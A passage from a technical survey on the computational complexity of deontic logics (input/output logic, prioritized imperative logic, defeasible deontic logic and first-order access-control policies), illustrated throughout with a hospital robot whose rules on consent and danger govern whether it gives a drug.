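The cautious reading can also discard a rule that few people would consider the source of the conflict. Sun and Robaldo repeat an example from Makinson and van der Torre with three rules for a dinner: if Alice is invited, invite Bob; if Bob is invited, invite Carol; if Carol is invited, do not invite Alice. Alice has been invited. Under out₃ the three rules together require the host not to invite Alice, which contradicts the facts, and dropping any one rule removes the contradiction. There are therefore three maximal subsets. One of them lacks the first rule, so the cautious reading does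 not require the host to invite Bob or Carol.

The constrained version also handles contrary-to-duty rules. Suppose a patient who is in no danger has refused the drug, and the robot gives it anyway. In out₁ the robot ought not to give the drug and ought to report giving it, and these two duties are consistent. Suppose the hospital then adds the rule that led to a contradiction in standard deontic logic, which says that a robot that has not given the drug ought not to report giving it. The duties remain consistent because the robot has given the drug, so the added rule does not apply.

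With out₃, the duty not to give the drug returns to an input that already contains the fact that the robot gave it. The input is then contradictory, so every rule fires. Makinson and van der Torre address this by requiring the output to be consistent with the facts as well as with itself. This removes the consent rule, and the remaining rules yield only the duty to report. But the output then omits the broken duty, so a controller meant to log violations has to find them by a separate calculation.

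### Two kinds of strong permission

A hospital may want to issue permissions as well as obligations. Input/output logic stores the permissions as a second list of pairs, in which (a, x) means "given a, x is permitted". Weak permission does not depend on this list, since x is weakly permitted if ¬x is not in the output of the obligations. Strong permission comes in two forms.

An action is *statically* permitted if it follows from the obligations together with a single permission from the list. The controller cannot combine permissions, so a robot that may give either of two painkillers is not necessarily permitted to give both.

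An action is *dynamically* permitted if forbidding it would bring the rules into conflict in some possible situation. In the standard example, one rule obliges people with a salary to pay tax, and another permits people over 18 to vote. These rules do not statically permit people with a salary to vote, since having a salary does not imply being over 18. They do permit it dynamically, because a ban on voting by people with a salary would conflict with the second rule when someone with a salary is over 18.

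Dynamic permission helps someone drafting rules by identifying prohibitions that they cannot add without contradicting a permission already granted. It is a poor guide to action, because a controller that relied on it would let a salaried child vote as long as nobody had entered the child's age.

Plain out₁ is also a poor basis for static permission when duties clash. Suppose the hospital keeps the consent rule but turns the danger rule into a permission. To test whether the drug is statically permitted, the controller adds the permission to the obligations, and the output again contains both g and ¬g. Everything follows from this contradiction, so unplugging the ventilator is also permitted. This is another reason to use a version with a consistency check.

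### What each question costs

In 2017 Sun and Robaldo worked out the complexity of these questions, which earlier work on input/output logic had neglected.

| Question | Systems | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Is x obligatory? | out₁, out₂, out₄ | coNP-complete |
| Is x weakly permitted? | out₁, out₂, out₄ | NP-complete |
| Is x statically permitted? | out₁, out₂, out₄ | coNP-complete |
| Is x dynamically permitted? | all four | Σ2p-complete |
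| Is x obligatory on the bold reading? | all four | Σ2p-complete |
| Is x obligatory on the cautious reading? | all four | Π2p-complete |

The proof for out₁ is short. The first question belongs to coNP because every no answer has a short proof in two parts:

1. For each rule that does not fire, it gives one assignment of true and false under which all the facts hold and the rule's condition fails.
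2. It gives one further assignment under which the duties of all the remaining rules hold and x fails.

With n rules, this takes at most n + 1 assignments. The first part can leave out rules that do not fire. Each omission only adds a duty to the set used in the second part, and if x does not follow from that larger set, it does not follow from the actual duties either.

The hardness half of the proof uses no norms. With an empty rule set, the output consists of the formulas that are true under every assignment, so x is "obligatory" exactly when it is a tautology. Recognizing tautologies is coNP-complete. The difficulty therefore comes from classical logic and would arise in a controller for any subject matter.

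The problem is still hard when the questions are only about simple actions. For example, with the single rule (φ, g) and no facts, the robot ought to give the drug exactly when φ is a tautology, which is hard to check in general. Complete information removes this difficulty if each duty is a single action or its negation, because the controller then only has to look through a list, as with plain prohibitions.

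Weak permission means there is no obligation to the contrary, so deciding it is the complement of the first question and is NP-complete. For static permission, the controller runs the obligation check once for each permission on the list. A no answer then needs one short proof per permission, and together these are still short, so the problem stays in coNP. Dynamic permission is harder because the controller must first find a situation in which a new prohibition would cause a conflict, then use an NP solver to confirm the conflict.

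### Settling the third system

Sun and Robaldo could only show that obligation checking for out₃ lies between coNP and Pᴺᴾ, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with calls to an NP solver. Their algorithm finds the rules that fire, adds the duties they impose to the facts, and repeats with the remaining rules. Each round of calls depends on the answers from the previous round, and there seemed to be no way to replace these rounds with one short proof.

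Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas (2023), in *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi*, showed that the problem is coNP-complete after all. In effect, they skip the rounds and guess the result. A short proof that x is not obligatory consists of a set J of rules and evidence for two claims: the facts and the duties in J fire no rule outside J, and the duties in J do not imply x. Each claim takes only a few assignments to show. Any such J contains every rule that the rounds would reach. Any extra rules are again harmless, because if the duties in J do not imply x, no subset of them does either.

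Weak permission is therefore NP-complete and static permission coNP-complete for out₃ too, by the same arguments as for the other systems. Deciding what is permitted stays in the same complexity classes even when obligations can trigger further rules.

Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas also translate each obligation check into a single propositional formula of polynomial size, which a SAT solver can test. For out₁ and out₃, the main part of the formula describes one output world and n + 1 input worlds, where n is the number of rules. Each world has its own copy of every variable. The hospital example has three rules and four variables, so it needs five copies of each variable, or 20 in total.

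Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas translate all four input/output systems into modal formulas without nested operators, and for such formulas the modal logics are no harder than coNP. Sun and Robaldo had argued that systems based on norms are computationally superior to those based on possible worlds, since modal logic is PSPACE-complete and group STIT is undecidable. But the lower complexity comes from not nesting obligations, and a user of modal logic can also avoid nesting them.

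### Why conflicts raise the cost

The last two rows of the table are one level higher because of the number of maximal consistent subsets. If there are three separate clashes between rules, and the controller can resolve each by dropping either of two rules, there are eight of these subsets. With 20 such clashes, there are 1,048,576.

To answer the bold question, an algorithm can guess a subset of the rules and use an NP solver to check that the subset's output is consistent, that adding any other rule would make it inconsistent, and that x follows. This puts the question in Σ2p. The cautious question is in Π2p because a no answer can be proved in the same way, using a subset from which x does not follow.

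To show that the problem is no easier than this, Sun and Robaldo reduce from quantified Boolean formulas. A typical Σ2p-complete problem is to decide whether there are truth values for p₁, …, pₘ such that a formula Φ is true for all truth values of q₁, …, qₙ. One can think of the p's as preparations that the robot might make and the q's as facts that it doesn't control. The reduction builds a rule set in which every rule applies unconditionally:

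- for each preparation, one rule requires it and another forbids it;
- one more rule requires ¬Φ.

Every maximal consistent subset contains exactly one rule from each pair, so it represents a choice of preparations. If some choice guarantees Φ, the corresponding subset cannot include the rule requiring ¬Φ, and its duties imply Φ, so Φ is obligatory on the bold reading. If no choice guarantees Φ, every choice is consistent with ¬Φ, so every maximal subset includes the rule requiring ¬Φ, and Φ is not obligatory on the bold reading. The controller's answer therefore determines whether the quantified formula is true. Replacing ¬Φ with Φ in the last rule gives the matching reduction for the cautious reading.

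No hospital would write a rule set that both requires and forbids every preparation. The reduction shows that the computation needed can grow very quickly with the number of unresolved clashes between rules. The people who write the rules can control that number, for example by ranking the rules.

### Ranking the rules

In 2008, the philosopher and logician Jörg Hansen devised prioritized imperative logic, a way of using priorities among rules. Sun, Zhao and Robaldo (2017) determined its complexity in *Norm-based deontic logic for access control, some computational results*. The procedure goes through the rules from most to least important. It treats each rule (a, x) as an ordinary implication, "if a then x", and keeps the rule if this implication is consistent with the facts and the implications kept so far, and otherwise skips it. The kept rules then produce obligations by out₁.

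Hansen's test case is the order puzzle. You are going to a party. Your mother tells you not to drive if you drink, your best friend tells you to drive to the party, and an acquaintance tells you to have a drink there. Your mother's order ranks highest and the acquaintance's lowest. A procedure that considered only orders whose conditions already hold would ignore your mother's, since you haven't drunk anything yet, and accept the other two, so you would drink and drive, which your mother forbade. Hansen's procedure keeps your mother's order from the start as "if you drink, you do not drive". It then keeps your friend's order and has to skip the acquaintance's, so you ought to drive and need not drink.

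Now rank the hospital's danger rule first, the consent rule second and the report rule third, and take the unconscious patient again:

1. The danger rule becomes "if life is in danger, the robot gives the drug". This is consistent with the facts, so the procedure keeps it.
2. The consent rule becomes "without consent, the robot does not give the drug". Together with the facts and the first implication, this is contradictory, so the procedure skips it.
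3. The report rule becomes "if the robot gives the drug without consent, it reports". The procedure keeps it.

Only one subset remains, and it requires the drug. Giving the drug is therefore obligatory and both weakly and strongly permitted, and withholding it is forbidden. The duty to report appears when the controller runs again after the robot has given the drug. Ranking the consent rule above the danger rule reverses the answer. The position of the report rule makes no difference, so the hospital only has to decide how to rank the consent and danger rules.

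If a priority order leaves some rules unranked, the procedure has to consider every complete ranking compatible with it, and x is obligatory only if every ranking makes it so. The number of subsets to consider is therefore large again. Sun and colleagues prove that obligation checking is Π2p-complete, weak permission Σ2p-complete and strong permission Π2p-complete. Their hardness proof uses essentially the rule set from the cautious case above, with no priorities. Sun (2016), in *Logic and Games of Norms*, obtains the same Π2p result with out₂, out₃ or out₄ in place of out₁. Adding a partial ranking therefore neither raises nor lowers the worst-case complexity.

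Other ways of handling priorities can be harder to compute. In John Horty's deontic default logic, a rule is excluded if stronger rules defeat it, and checking whether they do requires a search of its own. Sun places this logic at the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, where checking a guessed solution may require a solver for second-level problems.

### A fragment that runs in polynomial time

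For practical use in access control, where a program decides which users may open which files, Sun and colleagues identify a restricted form of imperative logic in which all these questions take polynomial time. It has four restrictions:

- The priorities rank all obligations strictly, without ties, and give each permission a definite place among them. Two permissions may remain unranked relative to each other.
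- Every fact is either an atom (a plain positive statement such as "life is in danger") or an implication from atoms to one atom, such as "if there is sepsis, life is in danger". Logicians call these strict Horn clauses.
- Every norm has a conjunction of atoms as its condition and a single atom as its duty.
- The query is a conjunction of atoms and negated atoms.

The first restriction leaves a single ranking and therefore a single subset, which the procedure finds with one consistency check per rule. This lowers the problem from the second level of the polynomial hierarchy to polynomial time with an NP solver. The restrictions on form then make the solver unnecessary. An algorithm can find what follows from strict Horn clauses by starting with the known atoms and adding the conclusion of each implication whose conditions it has already reached, until there are no new atoms to add.

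But the third restriction excludes too much. "Do not give the drug" is a negated atom, so it cannot be a duty in this fragment, and the hospital cannot write down its consent rule. No two rules in the fragment can conflict, because facts and rules all have positive conclusions and so hold together if every atom is true. Hansen's procedure therefore never has to skip a rule, and the priorities have no effect. The fragment also excludes the paper's own example of access denial, a command that Charles must not have access to a file unless Bob approves.

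Allowing duties to be negated atoms as well fixes this. Each rule still becomes a Horn clause, a clause with at most one positive atom, and consistency checks for Horn clauses also take polynomial time. The conditions must remain positive, so the hospital would replace the negated c with a new atom for "consent is missing". It could then write all three rules, rank them and get the answer above in polynomial time. The strict ranking and the simple conditions make this speed possible, and neither seems a serious restriction on a ward. Defeasible deontic logic restricts formulas in a similar way and achieves linear time.

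Sun finds other tractable cases by limiting which connectives may occur. For out₁ and out₃, obligation checking takes polynomial time if every formula uses only "and", or only "or". Allowing both makes it coNP-complete, even without negation. This approach helps the hospital less, because its rules contain "and" and "not", which together can express every other connective. The rules therefore belong to a hard class, even though each one is simple.

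### Permissions as exceptions

Priorities also let a permission act as an exception. Suppose again that the hospital turns the danger rule into a permission and ranks it above the consent rule. Under the definition Sun and colleagues use, the controller adds the permission to the obligations at its place in the ranking and runs Hansen's procedure. The permission displaces the consent rule, so the drug is strongly permitted. If the permission ranks below the consent rule, it has no effect on a patient who has not consented.

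However, weak permission ignores the list of permissions. The obligations alone still forbid the drug, so it is strongly permitted but not weakly permitted, and two controllers with the same rule set will give different answers if one tests for strong permission and the other for weak. To prevent this, Olszewski and colleagues propose that something is obligatory if it follows from the obligations and no strong permission contradicts it. Under this definition, the duty to withhold the drug lapses when life is in danger. The controller has to run two checks for each obligation, one for the duty and one for the exception.

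### Handing the rules to a SAT solver

Since most of these questions reduce to propositional satisfiability, a controller can use an existing SAT solver for the hard part. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2025) presents rio, an open-source program that does this. Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas's translation tests one proposed obligation at a time, whereas rio computes a short list of formulas from which all obligations follow. Steen chose this approach because an agent in a new situation may not know which obligations to ask about and could miss an important one. But computing the whole list takes more computation than answering a single query.

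For out₁, rio calls the solver once per rule to test whether the facts are inconsistent with the negation of the rule's condition. If they are, the rule fires. For out₃, rio repeats this until no new rule fires, which takes on the order of n² calls for n rules in the worst case. Reasoning by cases is harder because the program must find minimal groups of rules in which at least one rule is certain to fire, and there can be exponentially many such groups.

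Steen's procedure for handling conflicts starts with the full rule set. If that set's output is inconsistent, the procedure tries every subset with one rule fewer, and so on. In the worst case it examines all 2ⁿ subsets. The published outline can also return subsets that are not maximal, so it needs a further step to remove them. With the hospital's rules, it would find the two maximal subsets, but it would also split the inconsistent pair of the consent rule and the danger rule and return each rule alone. Under out₃, including these single-rule subsets would lose the cautious duty to report. In Steen's case study, rio's results contain only maximal subsets.

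That case study concerns the 2020 refusal by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court to follow a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on the European Central Bank's bond purchases, because it found the ruling methodically unsound. Steen encodes the conflict in nine norms. The output is contradictory without constraints, but adding them yields three maximal subsets, one matching the European court's position and two matching the German court's.

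On the cautious reading, the German court must follow the ruling if the ruling was methodically sound, which leaves the dispute open. On the bold reading, rio pools the duties from all three subsets before it draws consequences, and so reaches a contradiction again. Ranking the German court's norms on method above the European court's produces a duty not to follow the ruling, and the opposite ranking produces a duty to follow it. As with the hospital robot, the logic identifies exactly which priority the answer depends on, but that priority has to be set by somebody outside the system.

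Steen reports no running times. Input/output logic has only a few small benchmark problems, and no other program does the same job, so rio has not yet had a practical evaluation. Steen has in mind a much larger application than nine norms, a knowledge base that encodes the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation in input/output logic with quantifiers, which rio does not yet support.

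## Rules with exceptions in defeasible deontic logic

Unresolved conflicts between rules raise the complexity of constrained input/output logic to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The tractable fragment of imperative logic avoids this only by ranking all obligations. Defeasible logic, which the philosopher Donald Nute introduced in the 1980s, does not need a complete ranking. When two rules with opposite conclusions both apply and neither has priority, neither conclusion follows. Defeasible deontic logic adds obligations and permissions, and an algorithm can compute everything a rule set requires and permits in time proportional to the rule set's size.

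### Facts, rules and priorities

Maher, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, illustrates the three kinds of rule with birds:

- A strict rule has no exceptions. Emus are birds.
- A defeasible rule supports its conclusion unless there is evidence to the contrary. Birds fly.
- A defeater can block a conclusion but cannot support one. A heavy animal might not fly, so an emu's weight stops the inference that it flies without establishing that it doesn't.

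A superiority relation lists pairs of rules in which the first overrides the second. It may leave rules unranked but must not contain a cycle, and a pair matters only if its two rules have opposite conclusions. Every condition and conclusion is a literal, meaning a plain statement or its negation, so "kidney disease or liver disease" cannot be a condition or a conclusion.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses defeasible deontic logic to guide a learning agent. Its version of the logic separates constitutive rules, which establish facts ("sepsis puts life in danger"), from regulative rules, which create obligations. In *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) take the facts as given and leave out strict rules for simplicity, but add rules that create permissions. The rule d ⇒ Og means "if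 life is in danger, the robot ought to give the drug", and d ⇒ Pg means that in the same situation it may. An obligation can be a condition of another rule, but obligations cannot be nested.

### How a proof works

A proof that an action is obligatory has four steps:

1. Find a rule that makes the action obligatory and whose conditions all hold. A condition about the world holds if it is on the list of facts. A condition about an obligation holds if there is already a proof of that obligation.
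2. Collect all the rules on the other side, including defeaters and permissions to refrain.
3. Discard those with a condition that fails.
4. For each remaining opponent, find a superior rule for the action whose conditions hold.

If an opponent applies and has no such superior, the action is provably not obligatory. Proofs of permission work the same way, except that only contrary obligations count as opponents, since two permissions never conflict.

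Rules that support the same conclusion can jointly defeat the opposing rules, even if no single rule overrides them all, as long as each opposing rule is overridden by at least one supporting rule. In Maher's example, being a monotreme and having fur are reasons to think that a platypus is a mammal, while laying eggs and having a bill are reasons to think it is not. The monotreme rule overrides the egg rule and the fur rule overrides the bill rule, so the platypus is a mammal.

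The logic never derives two contradictory obligations if the facts contain none. If it derived both a duty to give a drug and a duty to withhold it, every applicable rule on either side would have a superior rule on the other. Because there are finitely many rules, following these superiors would eventually lead back to an earlier rule, which is impossible because the superiority relation has no cycles.

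### The robot's duties

For the unconscious patient, the facts are ¬c and d. The hospital ranks the danger rule above the consent rule and writes:

- Consent rule: ¬c ⇒ O¬g
- Danger rule: d ⇒ Og
- Report rule: Og, ¬c ⇒ Or

The danger rule applies because d is a fact. The only conflicting rule, the consent rule, also applies, but the danger rule is superior, so the robot ought to give the drug. Both conditions of the report rule now hold and no rule conflicts with it, so the robot ought to report as well. If the report rule had g as a condition instead of Og, the duty to report would not arise until the robot had given the drug.

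If the hospital forgets to rank the two rules, neither giving nor withholding the drug is obligatory, both are weakly permitted, and the duty to report disappears too. Nothing follows about the ventilator, because no rule mentions it. This is safer than the explosion of duties in standard deontic logic but easier to overlook, because one missing priority cancels the duty to save a life without producing a contradiction that would alert anyone.

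Even with the priority in place, giving the drug is obligatory and weakly permitted but not strongly permitted. In the logic of Governatori and colleagues, a strong permission requires a rule that grants it, and none of the hospital's rules does. A controller that acts only on strong permissions would therefore withhold a drug that it is obliged to give. Adding the rule d ⇒ Pg solves this. The consent rule opposes the new permission, but the danger rule already overrides the consent rule, and because of teamwork the new rule doesn't have to override it as well.

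### Computing every permission at once

Governatori and colleagues prove that an algorithm can compute all the obligations and strong permissions of a rule set, and everything that is provably not obligatory or not permitted, in time O(S). The running time is at most a constant multiple of S, the number of occurrences of literals plus the number of rules. The hospital's three rules contain seven literals and there are two facts, so S is 3 + 7 + 2 = 12. A thousand rules with three conditions and one duty each have size 5,000, plus one for each fact.

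The algorithm repeatedly simplifies the rule set:

1. It deletes conditions that the facts satisfy, and deletes any rule with a condition that fails.
2. When a rule has no conditions left, it compares the rule with its opponents. If every opponent is gone or has a superior, it records the rule's conclusion.
3. When no rule for an obligation or permission remains, it records that this obligation or permission cannot be derived.
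4. It uses each new result to delete further conditions and rules, and stops when nothing changes.

Weak permission needs no further computation. The drug is weakly permitted if the algorithm has recorded that withholding it is not obligatory.

Every deletion is permanent, so there can be no more deletions than symbols. Maher, who proved the linear bound for the logic without obligations, stores the rules in linked lists so that each deletion takes constant time. The deletions therefore take linear time in total. A rougher estimate would give quadratic time, because the algorithm may search the whole rule set once for each literal.

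The printed permission algorithm does not quite meet its stated bound. Its main loop rechecks every unsettled literal on each pass, so a long chain of rules checked in an unlucky order takes quadratic time. Maher's algorithm can avoid this by keeping a queue of newly proved conclusions. The measure S also leaves out the superiority relation, although a thousand rules for an action and a thousand against it allow a million ranked pairs. Maher's measure counts every symbol, including those in the superiority relation. The permission query is still in P despite both problems.

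A linear-time method can still have a large constant factor. Maher's method first rewrites the rule set to remove priorities and defeaters, and removing priorities can replace one rule with four and add two more for each ranked pair. Delores, the program based on this method, was very fast on large rule sets without priorities or defeaters, but the rewriting slowed it considerably on the rest. Delores computes all conclusions, but *Efficient Defeasible Reasoning Systems* also describes a program that evaluates individual queries, which is closer to what a controller needs when it checks one action.

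### Chains of duties

Governatori and colleagues write contrary-to-duty rules as chains. The rule x ⇒ O(a ⊗ b) means that a is obligatory when x holds, and if a is not done, b becomes obligatory. In one of their examples, a customer has to pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay with 5% interest, or else with 10%.

The hospital could combine its consent and report rules into ¬c ⇒ O(¬g ⊗ r). Suppose a patient in no danger has refused the drug and the robot gives it anyway, so the facts are ¬c and g. The danger rule does not apply and nothing else opposes the first duty, so the robot ought not to have given the drug. Because the robot did give it, the robot has broken this duty and now ought to report. The output contains both duties, so the controller can log the violation, whereas constrained input/output logic drops the broken duty.

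For the unconscious patient, however, the chain gives a different answer from the separate report rule. The danger rule defeats the duty to withhold the drug, and a chain stops at a duty that is not in force, so the robot need not report. This result is right for the Australian credit law that Governatori and colleagues encode, where a licence removes both the prohibition on credit activities and the penalty. A hospital that wants a record of every injection given without consent should keep the report rule separate.

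The chain also changes what counts as compliance. A customer who pays with 10% interest has complied with the chain, though less well than one who paid on time. If the contract consisted of three separate rules, the same customer would have broken two of them. Counting late payment with interest as compliance suits a contract, but few hospitals would accept that a robot complies with the consent rule if it injects a patient against their will and then reports it.

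The definition also treats a duty as broken whenever the facts do not list it as fulfilled. The customer therefore owes 5% interest as soon as the invoice arrives, and the robot has to report an injection it has not given unless its record explicitly includes ¬g. To avoid these results, someone has to supply complete facts about what the agent has done or add time to the logic.

### Why the computation is cheap

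Restricting rules to literals is not enough to make non-monotonic reasoning tractable. Default logic, an older system, lets a reasoner apply either of two conflicting rules, so the same rules can produce alternative sets of conclusions. Maher notes that deciding whether a conclusion belongs to all of these sets is coNP-hard, even when the facts are literals and the rules have a very simple form.

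Defeasible logic produces only one set of conclusions, because conflicting rules block each other when neither has priority. For 20 unresolved clashes between pairs of rules, it makes 20 comparisons, whereas input/output logic has to search through maximal consistent subsets. Maher also points out that conflicts are local, since only rules for a conclusion's negation can oppose it, and an algorithm can list those rules in advance.

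The logic also requires less computation because any condition missing from the list of facts fails. The algorithm never has to work out what would follow if that condition were true, so it avoids the reasoning by cases that makes classical consequence coNP-complete.

### Conclusions the logic misses

Suppose a blood test shows that a patient has kidney disease or liver disease, but not which. One rule forbids a drug for patients with kidney disease, and another forbids it for patients with liver disease. A classical reasoner considers both cases and concludes that the drug is forbidden. In defeasible deontic logic, neither disease is established as a fact, so neither rule applies and the drug is weakly permitted.

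Requiring strong permission does not reliably prevent this. If another rule permits the drug to anyone with a signed form, only the two prohibitions could defeat that permission, and neither applies any longer. Weaker inference in a monotonic logic only loses conclusions, but here a missed prohibition can produce a permission that the controller should not have granted.

An engineer can add "kidney or liver disease" as a separate literal and write a third prohibition that depends on it. This works for combinations someone has foreseen, but no fast translation can cover every combination unless P = NP, because deciding whether every way of filling in the open facts triggers some prohibition is coNP-complete. A cruder remedy is to record "kidney disease not excluded" as a fact whenever test results leave the question open, and to make the prohibition depend on that fact. This keeps the computation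 linear but also blocks the drug for many patients who could safely take it.

Unranked conflicts cause a similar loss. Suppose neither the consent rule nor the danger rule outranks the other. Suppose also that one hospital rule requires a note in the patient's record if giving the drug is obligatory, and another requires the note if withholding the drug is obligatory. Under out₃, the note is then obligatory in every maximal consistent subset, so it is also obligatory on the cautious reading. Defeasible logic derives neither duty about the drug, so it does not derive a duty to write the note.

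The logic also misses some conflicts because it treats only a statement and its negation as opposites. If patients A and B are both in danger and the robot has one dose, it gets a duty to give the dose to A and another to give it to B. The hospital would have to add rules such as "if patient A is in danger, do not give the dose to patient B" (90 rules for ten patients) and then rank them.

Stenseke describes a general trade-off in machine ethics between the best decision and one that a machine can reach in time. Here, much of the loss in decision quality depends on the quality of the records. If they show whether each condition in the rules holds, defeasible logic loses nothing by not reasoning about unknown facts. But duties to perform single actions are then easy to check in plain out₁ as well. On incomplete records, defeasible logic is faster partly because the problem it solves is easier,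 and a controller that uses it for prohibitions needs another safeguard against missing facts.

### Extensions that keep or lose the speed

Reasoning about time does not have to take much computation. Governatori and Terenziani (2007), in *Temporal extensions to defeasible logic*, add facts that last for a period and delays between a rule's conditions and its conclusion, and prove that the logic keeps its computational properties. Efficient algorithms also exist for deadlines, which would keep interest from falling due as soon as an invoice arrives. These rules place facts and duties on a single timeline. Deciding whether any sequence of events could satisfy a set of temporal requirements is a different problem, which is PSPACE-complete in linear temporal logic, a standard language for such requirements.

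Defeasible deontic logic can be extended with meta-rules, which are rules about other rules. For example, a hospital might have a rule that brings a stricter consent rule into force during an outbreak. Efficient algorithms also exist for two versions of the logic with meta-rules. The two versions differ in how they treat conflicts between rules.

Circular rules take somewhat more computation to handle. Suppose the drug may not be given if the pharmacy may not dispense it, and vice versa. If there is no other reason for either prohibition, the logic proves neither that the drug is forbidden nor that the prohibition cannot be derived. Weak permission requires the second proof, so the query gets no answer. Maher expects a version that detects such circles to take quadratic time, and *Embedding Defeasible Logic into Logic Programming* also notes that this fix requires more computation.

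Quantified rules can make the decision intractable. A rule about every patient, drug and nurse stands for one rule per combination, so with 100 of each it becomes a million rules. The number grows exponentially with the number of variables in a rule. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) describes a variant of defeasible logic, designed to scale to large problems, in which inference takes linear time for propositional rule sets but exponential time for arbitrary ones. If a hospital's rules never use more than three variables, the time is still bounded by a polynomial, though it may be too long in practice. If the language can also build new names without limit, such as "the guardian of the guardian of the patient", the search for a proof may never end, as in first-order logic.

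The problem also becomes intractable when the algorithm has to choose some of the facts or rules itself. Deciding whether the open facts can be filled in so that the drug is not forbidden is NP-complete here too, because the plain prohibitions in the reduction from 3-SAT are already defeasible rules. Choosing which of one's rules to put forward in a dispute so that a given conclusion follows is also NP-complete. The linear bound applies to computing the consequences of a fixed list of facts and rules, and a robot that is still deciding which facts to bring about has a harder problem.

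## Access policies written in first-order logic

A real consent rule covers every patient, but defeasible logic can handle it only by making a copy for each patient. Computer security has dealt with such general rules for decades, because computers constantly have to control which users may open which files. In *Using First-Order Logic to Reason about Policies*, Halpern and Weissman express such rules in first-order logic, which can state "for every patient" directly.

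### Policies as conditions for permission

In their format, a policy is a formula

∀x₁ … ∀xₘ (f ⇒ Permitted(t, t′)),

or the same formula with ¬Permitted. Here t is whoever acts, t′ is an action, and f is any first-order condition. A separate formula, the environment, contains the facts and may not mention Permitted. An action is permitted if the policies and the environment together imply Permitted(t, t′), and forbidden if they imply ¬Permitted(t, t′). If they imply neither, the policies do not regulate the action. Halpern and Weissman wanted to allow for this third case because documents such as the iTunes terms of sale forbid some actions and leave others unregulated.

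This permission query therefore concerns strong permission. Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues (2009) observe in *Permission to Speak* that access control uses only strong permission. If a computer opened every file its rules didn't mention, it would protect very little.

Two of the hospital's rules become:

- Consent rule: ∀p (¬Consented(p) ⇒ ¬Permitted(robot, give(p)))
- Danger rule: ∀p (InDanger(p) ⇒ Permitted(robot, give(p)))

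The term give(p) stands for giving the drug to patient p. The danger rule is now only a permission, because the language has no obligations. The hospital could express the duty as a ban on withholding the drug. But the rules would then forbid the robot both to give the drug to the unconscious patient and to withhold it. No contradiction would follow, because "give" and "withhold" are names of two different actions.

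### From undecidable to intractable

Suppose the only policy is "if f, the robot may give Ann the drug", and there are no facts. The permission follows exactly when f is valid, meaning true in every model, because a model where f is false satisfies the policy even if the action is not permitted. An algorithm that could always decide whether the permission follows could therefore decide which first-order formulas are valid, and no such algorithm exists. Halpern and Weissman show how much they have to remove from the language to make the problem decidable, and then tractable.

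| What policies and facts may contain | Does a permission follow? |
|---|---|
| Conditions that mix "for every" and "there is", even with a single switch between them | undecidable |
| Only "for every", but with functions such as "the guardian of x" | undecidable |
| Only "for every", no functions | coNEXPTIME-complete |
| The same, with a fixed limit on how many things a predicate relates | Π2p-complete |
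| The same, with no variables in the facts | NP-hard and coNP-hard |

(coNEXPTIME is to "no" answers what NEXPTIME is to "yes" answers.) Without functions, if a permission does not follow, there is a counterexample containing only the people and objects named in the query, the policies and the facts. With 100 names and predicates that relate at most two things, each predicate has at most 10,000 possible instances, so an algorithm can guess which of them are true. Checking that the guess violates no policy is a coNP problem, because values for the variables are enough to prove a violation. This puts the permission query in Π2p. Without a limit on how many things a predicate can relate, the guess can be exponentially long.

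Even when the facts contain no variables, two difficulties remain. The controller may have to reason by cases, which makes the query coNP-hard. It also has to match rules to facts. If the robot may unlock a ward when ten staff members have all trained with one another, the controller has to find ten such people, and this search is NP-hard when the required number can grow with the policy.

### Testing the hospital's rules

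Halpern and Weissman then give four restrictions that together make the query easy:

1. The facts are plain statements about named individuals, or denials of such statements.
2. No literal in the policies is *bipolar*, meaning that no other literal can become its negation when the variables take suitable values. To test this, one first writes each policy as a clause, a list of alternatives joined by "or".
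3. Nothing mentions equality.
4. Every variable in a policy also appears inside its Permitted.

The algorithm takes O((E + P·q) log E) time, where E, P and q are the lengths of the facts, the policies and the permission in question. This is nearly linear in the size of the database. The first three restrictions ensure that any permission that follows from the policies follows from a single one, so the algorithm can check them one at a time. The fourth ensures that a query such as "may the robot give Ann the drug?" fixes every variable in a policy, so the algorithm only has to look up that policy's conditions.

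As clauses, the hospital's rules are:

- Consent rule: Consented(p) ∨ ¬Permitted(robot, give(p))
- Danger rule: ¬InDanger(p) ∨ Permitted(robot, give(p))

If the record includes the facts that Ann is in danger and has not consented, the rules and facts satisfy every restriction except the second. The two clauses end in literals that negate each other.

This failure affects which actions are permitted, as well as speed. For Ann, the rules contradict each other, so every statement follows from them, including that the robot may unplug the ventilator. Another patient, Ben, is in danger, but his record does not show whether he has consented. The danger rule permits the robot to give him the drug. Under the consent rule, the robot has this permission only if Ben has consented, so the two rules together imply that he has. If a third rule lets the robot show the records of consenting patients to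 students, it may show them Ben's.

Halpern and Weissman found the same effect in a university's rules. Faculty members may chair committees, students may not, and anyone who is not a faculty member may take naps. Since no one can be both allowed and forbidden to chair committees, the rules imply that no student is a faculty member, and therefore that students may take naps.

They also define a larger tractable language, Lithium, which allows one bipolar literal in each clause. The consent and danger rules on their own are in Lithium. With two bipolar literals in a clause, the number of consequences to consider can be infinite. Queries are always in Lithium if the facts are of the plain kind and the policies have only positive conditions that don't mention Permitted. The tractable imperative logic proposed for access control also requires positive conditions. Lithium makes the answer fast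 to compute but doesn't change it, so in Ann's case the robot is still permitted to unplug the ventilator.

The remedy is to compare each permitting policy with each denying one and work out what the pair implies about the world. If the facts or a single policy already imply it, the controller can ignore the denying policies when it looks for permissions, and the rule set cannot contradict itself as long as the facts are consistent. Otherwise somebody has to add a fact or change a rule, and Halpern and Weissman suggest asking the author of the policies. The hospital's pair implies that everyone in danger has consented. This is false, so the consent rule has to change:

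∀p (¬Consented(p) ∧ ¬InDanger(p) ⇒ ¬Permitted(robot, give(p)))

The robot may now give Ann the drug, and the rules imply nothing about Ben's consent. The permitting and denying rules, taken separately, also satisfy all four restrictions. The new condition has the same effect as the priority in defeasible logic, but the policy's author has to write every such exception by hand. A consistency check on the original rules alone would have missed the problem, because they are consistent as long as nobody is both in danger and without consent.

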